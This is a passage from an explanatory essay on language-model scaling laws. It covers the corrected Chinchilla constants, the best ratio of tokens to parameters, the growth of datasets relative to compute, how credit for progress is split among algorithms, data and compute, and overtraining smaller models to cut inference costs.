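where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponent for parameters has β on top and the exponent for tokens has α, which can look like a mistake. But if α is small, the parameter term shrinks slowly as the model grows, so the model has to grow faster for that term to keep up with the other. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute.

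### The corrected constants

DeepMind's first two methods agreed closely, but the formula gave a different answer. With the constants DeepMind published, the best training run would use about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering the results of 245 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitting the formula without five outliers.

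| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Parameters grow as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | C^0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | C^0.51 |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them up. This made the remaining errors so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

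The early stop also explained why DeepMind's range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would have required 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of the exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

The correction made the three methods agree. For Gopher's compute, the corrected constants give a best model of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. That is very close to Chinchilla's size, which DeepMind had chosen mainly from the first two methods.

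### Twenty tokens per parameter

The usual summary of the result is to train on 20 tokens for every parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this as the rule of thumb. If D = 20N, then

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For Gopher's compute, N² is 5.76 × 10²³ / 120 = 4.8 × 10²¹. N is therefore about 69 billion parameters, and D is 20 times that, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. In general, the number of tokens is about 1.8 times the square root of the compute in FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 18 trillion tokens.

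The corrected formula also shows why a developer can't keep increasing only one of the two factors:

| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's shortage of text raised its loss much more than its limited size did. Making the model ten times as large without adding text would lower the loss by 0.028. A second tenfold increase would lower it by 0.012 and a third by less than 0.006. Each increase would multiply the compute by ten. Even with unlimited parameters, the loss couldn't fall below 1.95 on 300 billion tokens. A developer who increased parameters and text together could reach that loss with about 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute. Adding text to a model of fixed size runs into a similar limit, because the parameter term doesn't change.

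### Why the 2020 experiments gave a different answer

DeepMind suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. DeepMind argued that the loss partway through such a run is higher than if the learning rate had already finished falling, which makes short runs look worse than they are. Two later studies found that the schedule hardly affected the split between parameters and data.

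Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traced most of the difference to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count. The number of embedding parameters depends on the model's width, which grows only as the cube root of the number of other parameters if the model keeps its proportions. By Pearce and Song's fit, a model with a million other parameters has 4.7 million embedding parameters, which is most of the model, while one with a billion has 47 million, which is a small part of it.

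When embeddings make up most of a model, making the rest of it a thousand times as large increases the total only about tenfold. The loss then seems to improve very slowly with the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. In the formula, α shrinks to a third of its value, and the best model size grows as

C^(β/(α/3+β)) = C^0.76

instead of C^0.51. Pearce and Song simulated training runs with the corrected Chinchilla formula, using models as small as those of 2020 and leaving out the embeddings. The best size grew as C^0.78, close to the C^0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published. They also trained five tiny models, none with more than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with them, so small models could have given the right answer if the researchers had counted every parameter.

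In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 experiment and then changed one part of the method at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from an exponent of 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size.

| Method | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 |
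|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters of the embeddings and of the last layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for each token. This made small models seem to need less compute than they did. Their warmup, the early part of training when the learning rate rises from a low value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Those models had to process extra text to finish the warmup, so the best number of tokens started too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow slowly as compute increased. The large batches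 used in 2020 were also a problem for small models, which made only a few hundred updates before their compute ran out.

In the final row, the learning rate never falls and the result still matches Chinchilla's, which rules out DeepMind's explanation. Porian and colleagues used models of at most 901 million parameters, so their experiments are weak evidence about the largest models. But Pearce and Song independently reached the same conclusion as Porian and colleagues by a different method, which makes it very likely that the 2020 exponent was a measurement error.

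### Whether the best ratio is always 20

The exponents in the loss formula determine whether the best number of tokens per parameter changes as compute grows, and the constants A and B determine how high it is. If both exponents are exactly one third, as *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues, the best parameter and token counts both grow as the square root of compute. The best number of tokens per parameter is then (B/A)³, so a change to the data or network design that doubled B would raise it eightfold. On this view, there is no reason to expect 20 tokens per parameter to be right for every kind of text.

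The evidence on whether the ratio changes with compute is mixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ from those given by a standard formula by up to 15 percent. They refitted the law using three ways of counting parameters. Each time, the ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and fell by about one token per parameter or less for each tenfold increase in compute. This supports the original analysis, but Schaeffer and colleagues reused DeepMind's runs, so they couldn't test whether other models behave the same way.

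In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 new models and concluded that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute. They estimate that a ratio of 20 is right only between about 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. In their formula, Farseer, the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model, while in DeepMind's it is the same for all sizes. In six tests beyond the range of the fit, including one on a model with 25 billion parameters, Farseer's predictions were off by 0.5 percent on average and those of a Chinchilla-style formula by 2.7 percent.

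Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 also have high ratios. This is weak support, because developers often train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to use. Stronger support comes from DeepMind, which had noticed a slight curve in its own data, suggesting that its rule might overestimate the best size for very large models. However, *Neural Scaling Universality* finds that square-root growth fits the Farseer results too. If researchers can draw both conclusions from the same runs, the runs probably don't extend far enough to settle the matter.

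The kind of text more clearly affects the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared models trained on code with 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP and found much lower loss at 150 tokens per parameter than at 20. This is consistent with DeepMind's similar exponents for code and ordinary text, since two kinds of text can have the same exponents and very different ratios. For web text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of only 10 to 12. That ratio stayed the same as compute grew and hardly changed with the method of selecting the text.

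Researchers disagree about the effect of data quality. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that better data favours larger models. According to the published exponents collected in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's best model size grew as C^0.45 on an early version of its data, C^0.52 on a later version and C^0.58 on OpenWebText2, which DeepSeek considered the best of the three. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek ran out of text in this fairly small dataset and repeated some of it, which would make extra tokens look less useful than they are.

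Czech and colleagues also found a problem with DeepMind's second method, which many developers have adopted. The method fits a parabola to the curve of loss against model size, but the curve isn't exactly a parabola, and the tested sizes are often not centred on the best one. When they applied the method to the small runs Meta had used to plan Llama 3, it overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest Llama 3 model by about 60 percent. But the error would waste only 6.5 percent of the compute, because the loss changes very little near the best split between model size and data.

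These disagreements affect forecasts of dataset size less than they seem to. With compute fixed, the number of tokens grows only as the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, because a higher ratio also means a smaller model. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP. That tenfold range corresponds to between 8 and 26 trillion tokens, a factor of about three.

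### What 100 times more compute implies

By 2022, forecasters had three rules for how data should grow with compute. The figures for the biological anchors are based on the assumption that compute per sample is proportional to the number of parameters.

| Rule | Data grows as | 100 times the compute | 300,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | C^0.27 | 3.5 times the data | 30 times |
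| Biological anchors (2020) | C^0.44 | 7.7 times | 270 times |
| Chinchilla (2022) | C^0.50 | 10 times | 550 times |

The last column uses the increase that OpenAI had charted between 2012 and 2017. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the biological anchors and Chinchilla rules differ by less than the uncertainty in either. But Cotra counted samples of experience rather than tokens, so the two rules can imply similar growth in data and still imply very different amounts of data for a particular system.

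A forecaster who had relied on the 2020 law had to raise both the starting estimate of dataset size and its growth rate. A model with Gopher's compute should have trained on nearly five times as much text as Gopher did. With compute doubling every 9.9 months, the optimal number of training tokens would double about every 20 months instead of every three years.

Neither rule is safe to apply outside language. In the studies that Czech and colleagues collected, the exponent for data ranges from 0.23 for one type of protein model to 0.66 for a model of text and images. With 100 times the compute, data would therefore grow by a factor of about 3 to 20, depending on the model.

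### The supply of text

DeepMind projected that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. The researchers wrote that these amounts were far more than anyone was using and that collecting data deserved more attention.

In July 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist took this further in a post called *chinchilla's wild implications*, arguing that data had replaced model size as the main limit on language models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the post's estimated supply of 3.2 trillion tokens is enough to train a 160-billion-parameter model with 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times GPT-3's compute. Under the compute-optimal law of 2020, the same text would have been enough for nearly 200,000 times GPT-3's compute. The expected data shortage therefore moved from more than a decade away to a few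 years away.

Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, tried to put a date on it. Nardo first looked at 45 language models published between 2018 and 2022 to see which rule developers had been following:

| | Yearly growth in parameters | Yearly growth in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Actual models | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| If developers had followed the 2020 law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
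| If they had followed DeepMind's formula | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |

Developers had been somewhere between the two. Nardo extended the actual trend and calculated that training would use up 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025, or in December 2023 if developers switched to DeepMind's formula. Once those tokens ran out, all further growth in compute would have to go into larger models, so the discovery that data mattered more could eventually make parameter counts grow faster.

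The date depends heavily on the inputs. Nardo used DeepMind's original constants, which overestimate the data needed. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives about May 2024. The estimate of the data supply was a bigger problem. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Unless Meta repeated its text about five times, far more than 3.2 trillion tokens were available.

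Nardo also pointed out that a hard limit is unrealistic. Text becomes more expensive as developers use up the easy sources, so they would gradually shift towards larger models and less text than the compute-optimal amount. Companies with large private collections, such as Google and Facebook, would have an advantage. Progress would be faster on tasks such as elementary mathematics, for which a program can generate endless examples, than on tasks such as school biology. In the comments, one reader expected developers to get around the limit by having models generate text and keeping only what passed some test.

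It was less obvious whether the result should make forecasters expect advanced AI sooner or later. Developers could improve their models at once by dividing compute better between parameters and data, which is a reason to expect it sooner. But this gain comes only once. By the corrected formula, DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute, a saving equal to about ten months of compute growth at the rate of the time. A shortage of text is a reason to expect advanced AI later, and it would slow progress for much longer than ten months.

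Nardo had another reason to expect faster progress. People learn language from far less text than models do, so there must be better ways to learn from data, and researchers now knew where to look. Nardo compared this to finding out that a friend with a good marathon time has been running with untied shoelaces. One commenter replied that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, but nobody knew how to make a model learn as efficiently as a person. This is a strong objection to basing a forecast on the argument, because the human example shows that better learning is possible but not when researchers will achieve it.

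## Measuring dataset growth and separating its effect from that of compute

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws describe how developers should divide their compute. To find out how quickly datasets have actually grown, someone has to look up the size of each one. In 2022, Epoch AI did this for more than 200 notable models. A model qualified if its paper had over 1,000 citations, if it advanced the state of the art, or if it had clear historical or practical importance. The researchers took each dataset's size from the paper and fitted an exponential trend for each domain:

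| Domain | Models | Yearly growth in dataset size | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 79 | 1.7-fold | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Vision | 55 | 1.2-fold | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Speech | 13 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Games | 12 | 1.2-fold | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Recommendation | 11 | 1.1-fold | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Drawing | 10 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 4.4 |

Only the language and vision samples are large enough for firm conclusions. Most of the recommendation systems, for example, were entries for the same prize and were trained on the same dataset.

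Dataset sizes also jumped at times, which the yearly rates don't show. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 were trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a set of about 60,000 handwritten digits. Then a few much larger datasets appeared, including a version of Google's JFT with three billion images. In language, some notable models before 2014 were trained on fewer than 200,000 words, while nearly all of those after 2016 used more than 100 million. Growth seemed to speed up around 2014, but the researchers had too few models to be sure.

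Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, based on models from 2010 to 2025. That is much faster than the older estimate of 1.7-fold, whose data go back to 1990 and so cover a different period.

### Unique data or tokens processed

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which republishes Epoch AI's numbers, defines these figures as counts of unique data points. The unit differs by domain, such as images for vision and time steps for games.

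For language, the page gives the unit as words in one place and tokens in another, and Epoch AI's table also mixes the two. The table lists 580 billion data points for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, PaLM's compute implies about 770 billion tokens, or 580 billion words at three quarters of a word per token, so this entry appears to be in words. The entry for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 16 trillion, is in tokens. Switching from words to tokens inflates measured growth by at most a third, or about 3 percent a year over a decade.

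Repetition causes a bigger problem because the entries don't count it consistently. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion matches the number of words in its whole collection, although training used less than half of that text. Chinchilla's entry is the 1.4 trillion tokens it processed, including repeats. A 2019 version of the language model Transformer-XL had a dataset of 100 million words, and its listed compute implies that training went through them more than a thousand times.

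### The elasticity of data with respect to compute

The elasticity is the growth rate of log D divided by the growth rate of log C. It corresponds to the exponent on compute in the scaling laws for compute-optimal training tokens, which is 0.27 in the 2020 law and 0.50 in the 2022 law.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute in all domains has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. With data growing 3.7-fold, the elasticity is

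log 3.7 / log 4.4 = 0.88

Using the rate for all domains is reasonable here because Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) reports similar growth for recent large language models. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the most advanced language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6. That range gives an elasticity between 0.73 and 0.94.

The doubling times for training compute that Sevilla and colleagues found before and after 2010 imply average growth of 2.2-fold a year from 1990 to 2022 across all domains, which can be roughly compared with the 2022 dataset study. The table also includes Nardo's 45 language models.

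| Datasets | Yearly growth in data | Yearly growth in compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, to 2022 | 1.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.26 |
| Language, 1990 to 2022 | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.64 |
| Nardo's language models, 2018 to 2022 | 2.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 0.43 |
| Language, 2010 to 2025 | 3.7-fold | 4.4-fold | 0.88 |
| Language, against compute since 2020 | 3.7-fold | 5-fold | 0.81 |

Most of these rates come from different sets of models, so a better comparison uses models whose dataset size and compute are both known. Twelve models in Epoch AI's language table, from mid-2019 to 2025, used more compute than any model listed before them. For these models, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of dataset size against the logarithm of compute has a slope of 0.73, with a 95 percent range of about 0.55 to 0.91. This slope is higher than the dataset-size exponent in either scaling law.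 If training had used each token once, the number of parameters would have grown only as C^0.27, the reverse of the 2020 law's exponents.

The elasticity has not been constant. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in 2022, compute rose eightfold, and the elasticity was 0.22 measured by listed dataset size or 0.45 measured by tokens processed. How data is counted therefore matters as much as which of the two laws is used. Between PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, tokens processed grew faster than compute, with an elasticity of 1.1. Some of this growth was a one-time correction, as developers who had trained on too little text caught up with the 2022 finding. Earlier, language researchers had also moved from many passes over small benchmark texts to about one pass over a large crawl, which raised unique data faster than tokens processed. Neither change can continue indefinitely, so an elasticity of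 0.73 or 0.88 is a poor guide to future data needs.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected dataset sizes in two ways, from their historical growth and from the compute-optimal size for future training budgets. The two methods give different forecasts. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year and the compute-optimal dataset size is proportional to the square root of compute, datasets would grow 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 1.7-fold growth measured at the time.

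### Why the optimal path hides the effect of data

Knowing that data grew along with compute doesn't show how much of AI's improvement came from data. If every developer chose the compute-optimal split, no amount of historical evidence could show this by itself. On the optimal path from 2022, log N and log D are both straight-line functions of log C, so all three move in lockstep. Substituting the optimal N and D into the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gives

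L = E + A × G^(−α) × (C/6)^(−γ) + B × G^β × (C/6)^(−γ)

where γ = αβ/(α+β) and G is the constant from the optimal split. The parameter term and the data term now fall at the same rate, so they merge:

L = E + K × (C/6)^(−γ)

with K = A × G^(−α) + B × G^β. Loss depends on compute alone. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, γ is about 0.18, and limited data causes 49 percent of the loss above E at every scale. But a forecaster who sees only the curve of loss against compute can't recover that percentage.

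Recording N and D for each model doesn't help if all the models are on the path. The data term is always the same multiple of the parameter term, so these two formulas fit every model perfectly:

L = 1.82 + 940/N^0.348

L = 1.82 + 4,280/D^0.366

The first gives all the credit to model size and the second gives it all to data. They disagree only when someone leaves the path. Suppose text runs out at 1.3 trillion tokens, the optimal amount for Gopher's compute, and developers put the next thousandfold increase in compute entirely into larger models. The loss starts at 1.98 under every formula:

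| Formula | Predicted loss after 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Parameters only | 1.83 |
| Compute only | 1.87 |
| Parameters and data | 1.90 |
| Data only | 1.98 |

A compute-only forecast is therefore too optimistic in this case, even though it matched the past exactly.

Training runs that hold compute fixed but vary how it is split between model size and data separate the effect of dataset size from that of compute. When compute is fixed, the product of parameters and training tokens is also fixed, so a larger model trains on less text. The parameters-only formula predicts that the largest model will do best, and the data-only formula predicts that the smallest will. In DeepMind's fixed-budget runs, the best model was between these extremes. How quickly the loss rises on either side of that model's size shows how much parameters and data each matter.

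### Dividing the credit among historical models

Developers have not all increased data and compute in the same proportion, so a statistical analysis can try to separate their effects. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied about a hundred image classifiers. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the main result is that better algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute every nine months. Algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the improvement in the classifiers' performance, compute for 30 to 55 percent and larger datasets for 10 to 30 percent.

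Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected results for over 400 language models, of which about 231 had the necessary information. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their losses come from three standard collections of text. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D in the loss formula with effective quantities that grow with the publication date:

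N_eff = N × e^(a × years) and D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The rates a and b measure how quickly researchers learned to do more with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

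They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for the improvement from an older model to a newer one among the factors behind it. The method switches each factor from its old value to its new one in every possible order, then averages the improvement that factor brings.

| Change | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
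| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| 2016 recurrent network to 2018 transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 2018 transformer to Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

The paper's summary credits 60 to 95 percent of the gains to compute, but this range combines the first two columns, so it includes the effect of data. A reader who saw only the summary could conclude that data hardly mattered, though for GPT-3 it made up two fifths of the share credited to compute.

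The split is uncertain because scaling and new algorithms arrived together, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge makes them hard to separate. Anson Ho later wrote, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from data to parameters. The estimate of the total gain was more stable, but with updated data its 95 percent range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

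The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the analysis underestimates algorithmic progress if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, because it attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute. It overestimates progress if those developers use less compute than others. Whitfill's summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports errors of up to fourfold in a simulation and weak evidence that Epoch AI's estimate is nine times too high.

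### The gain from moving to the Chinchilla split

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main kind of recurrent network before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

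Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |

Switching to the Chinchilla split counts as an algorithmic gain because it lowers the loss for the same compute, although the change was to train smaller models on more text. The gain grows with scale because the 2020 law and the Chinchilla law recommend increasingly different amounts of text. Ho and colleagues had calculated a similar gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models. Both figures apply to a developer who had followed the 2020 law exactly. Many hadn't, so their gain was probably smaller.

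This gain also probably does not belong in an explanation of the 22,000-fold figure. Ho and colleagues' formula includes parameters (N) and data (D) separately, so a better split between them should appear as more data and fewer parameters, not as progress over time. Without the factor of 3.7, the unexplained part grows from 6.5-fold to about 24-fold.

The extrapolation is also long, since none of the transformers had more than 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably. The researchers did not test datasets, but they suggest that better data could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap, along with better tokenizers, other innovations and errors in their own exponents.

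### Better data counted as better algorithms

Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given performance, but better training text also reduces that compute. If careful filtering makes each token worth twice as much, the data term becomes B/(2D)^β, as if the algorithm had become twice as efficient with data. Neither C nor D changes, because neither depends on the quality of the text. An analysis that includes only parameters, tokens and dates therefore attributes the improvement to the date. Ho and colleagues state that their efficiency gains include improvements in data quality and that their method can't separate these from algorithmic improvements.

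Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for a large part of these gains. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data that people write and label, each had around a billion dollars in revenue.

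The Qwen3 example combines the effects of data quality and quantity. According to Epoch AI's table, the largest Qwen3 model trained on 18 times as much text as the largest Llama 2 model and used six times as much compute. Millidge admits that he has little hard evidence and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same amount of compute.

A year later, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reported an experiment of this kind. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each compute budget, they varied the split between parameters and tokens to find the best one. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

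At the largest budget, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from the data came almost entirely from its quality rather than its size, because even the smallest collection held about 9 billion tokens, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 6 billion.

The two gains overlap, though. Patel and Han found that recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains from data (12.0-fold) and recipe (3.7-fold) would give 44-fold. So a developer who already had the new data gained only about 1.25-fold from the new recipe, and one who already had the new recipe gained about 4-fold from the new data. The Shapley method, which averages over the two orders in which data and recipe can be added, attributes about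 70 percent of the combined gain to data.

An estimate for a slightly larger model is similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's performance for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. It splits this 600-fold saving into guessed factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making better use of the chips and 8 from better data. The guesses were chosen to fit the total, so they show only that a large role for data is plausible.

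### How far the data explanation goes

If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, better data can explain at most the remaining factor of 6.5 in the 22,000-fold gain, or about a fifth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This argument against Millidge depends on the measure used, which is loss on fixed collections of ordinary text. Exam-style training data may raise benchmark scores a lot while hardly lowering that loss. In the comments on a repost of Millidge's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one reader made the same argument using an earlier version of the results, which left a gap of only about threefold. The reader noted that the argument might not apply to performance on practical tasks. A co-author of the study replied that the team had not claimed that data filled the gap, and that little can be inferred from its measure about capabilities in general.

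The two groups also studied different periods. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues explain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, while Patel and Han started in 2019 with a transformer. Both groups can be right if the large change in design came first and better data produced most of the later gains on benchmarks.

It is much less certain whether that holds for the largest models. Patel and Han used less than a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. They point out that a small model has to be selective about what it learns, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design improvements also exist to keep very large training runs stable, and a small experiment doesn't measure their benefit. The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. In Patel and Han's tests, the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code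 and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose.

Comparisons of existing large models can't settle the question. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the nanochat post, points out that Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as evidence of unpublished improvements in method. The post's author answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody had trained Gopher's design on the other models' data, so either explanation could be right.

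Some of the gain from better data may come from compute that nobody counted. Developers now often train a smaller model on text generated by a larger one, or train it to imitate the larger model's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an earlier Google language model, with 3 percent of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT was trained using BERT, and training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute.

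## 2023 to 2026: training runs that loosened the tie

Under the 20-to-1 rule of 2022, anyone who knows a model's training compute, C, can estimate its training tokens, D, as D ≈ √(20C/6). This works well when the developer followed the rule. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's table of open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Its training compute was about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from which the rule also gives 3.5 trillion tokens.

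For any other ratio of tokens to parameters, the size of the error follows from C = 6ND:

actual tokens / inferred tokens = √(tokens per parameter / 20)

Estimating dataset size from compute with the ratio of tokens to parameters recommended in 2022 gives only a tenth of the true token count for a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent ones had 20 times the recommended ratio. At that level, the estimate is less than a quarter of the true count.

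### Overtraining

The Chinchilla split minimises the compute needed to train a model, but a developer also pays each time someone uses it. Processing a token in use takes only the forward pass, or about 2N FLOP, so a model with half the parameters costs half as much to run. Meta cited this as a reason for building its small LLaMA models in 2023. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, then worked out how far a developer should go. For a chosen loss, they minimised the compute for training and use together:

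total compute = 6ND + 2NT

T is the number of tokens the model will process over its working life, counting both the users' requests and the model's replies. Making the model one percent smaller lowers the whole total by one percent. To keep the loss the same, the developer has to train on more text, but this raises only the first term. With the loss formula from 2022, the two effects balance when

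α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/3D)

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition. If using the model will take as much compute as training it, T is 3D and the bracket equals two. The developer should then train a smaller model on more text, making the parameter term twice as large, relative to the data term, as under Chinchilla's rule.

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text can match that quality with 1.7 × 10²² fewer FLOP across training and use, a reduction of 17 percent. Running the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10²² fewer FLOP, but training it for longer adds about 0.7 × 10²².

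Training a smaller model on more text saves more total compute the more the model is used. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28 percent. Training compute rises by only 29 percent, so someone using the 20-to-1 rule to estimate text from compute would infer 14 percent more text instead of 184 percent more. These figures use DeepMind's original constants, which later work corrected. The developer also has to guess how much the model will be used before training starts.

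The calculation is useful only if small models keep learning from so much text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using each token once. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger models were trained on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, and their loss did not plateau either. But a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much extra text would help at the extreme ratios.

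Llama 3 8B is an extreme case. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

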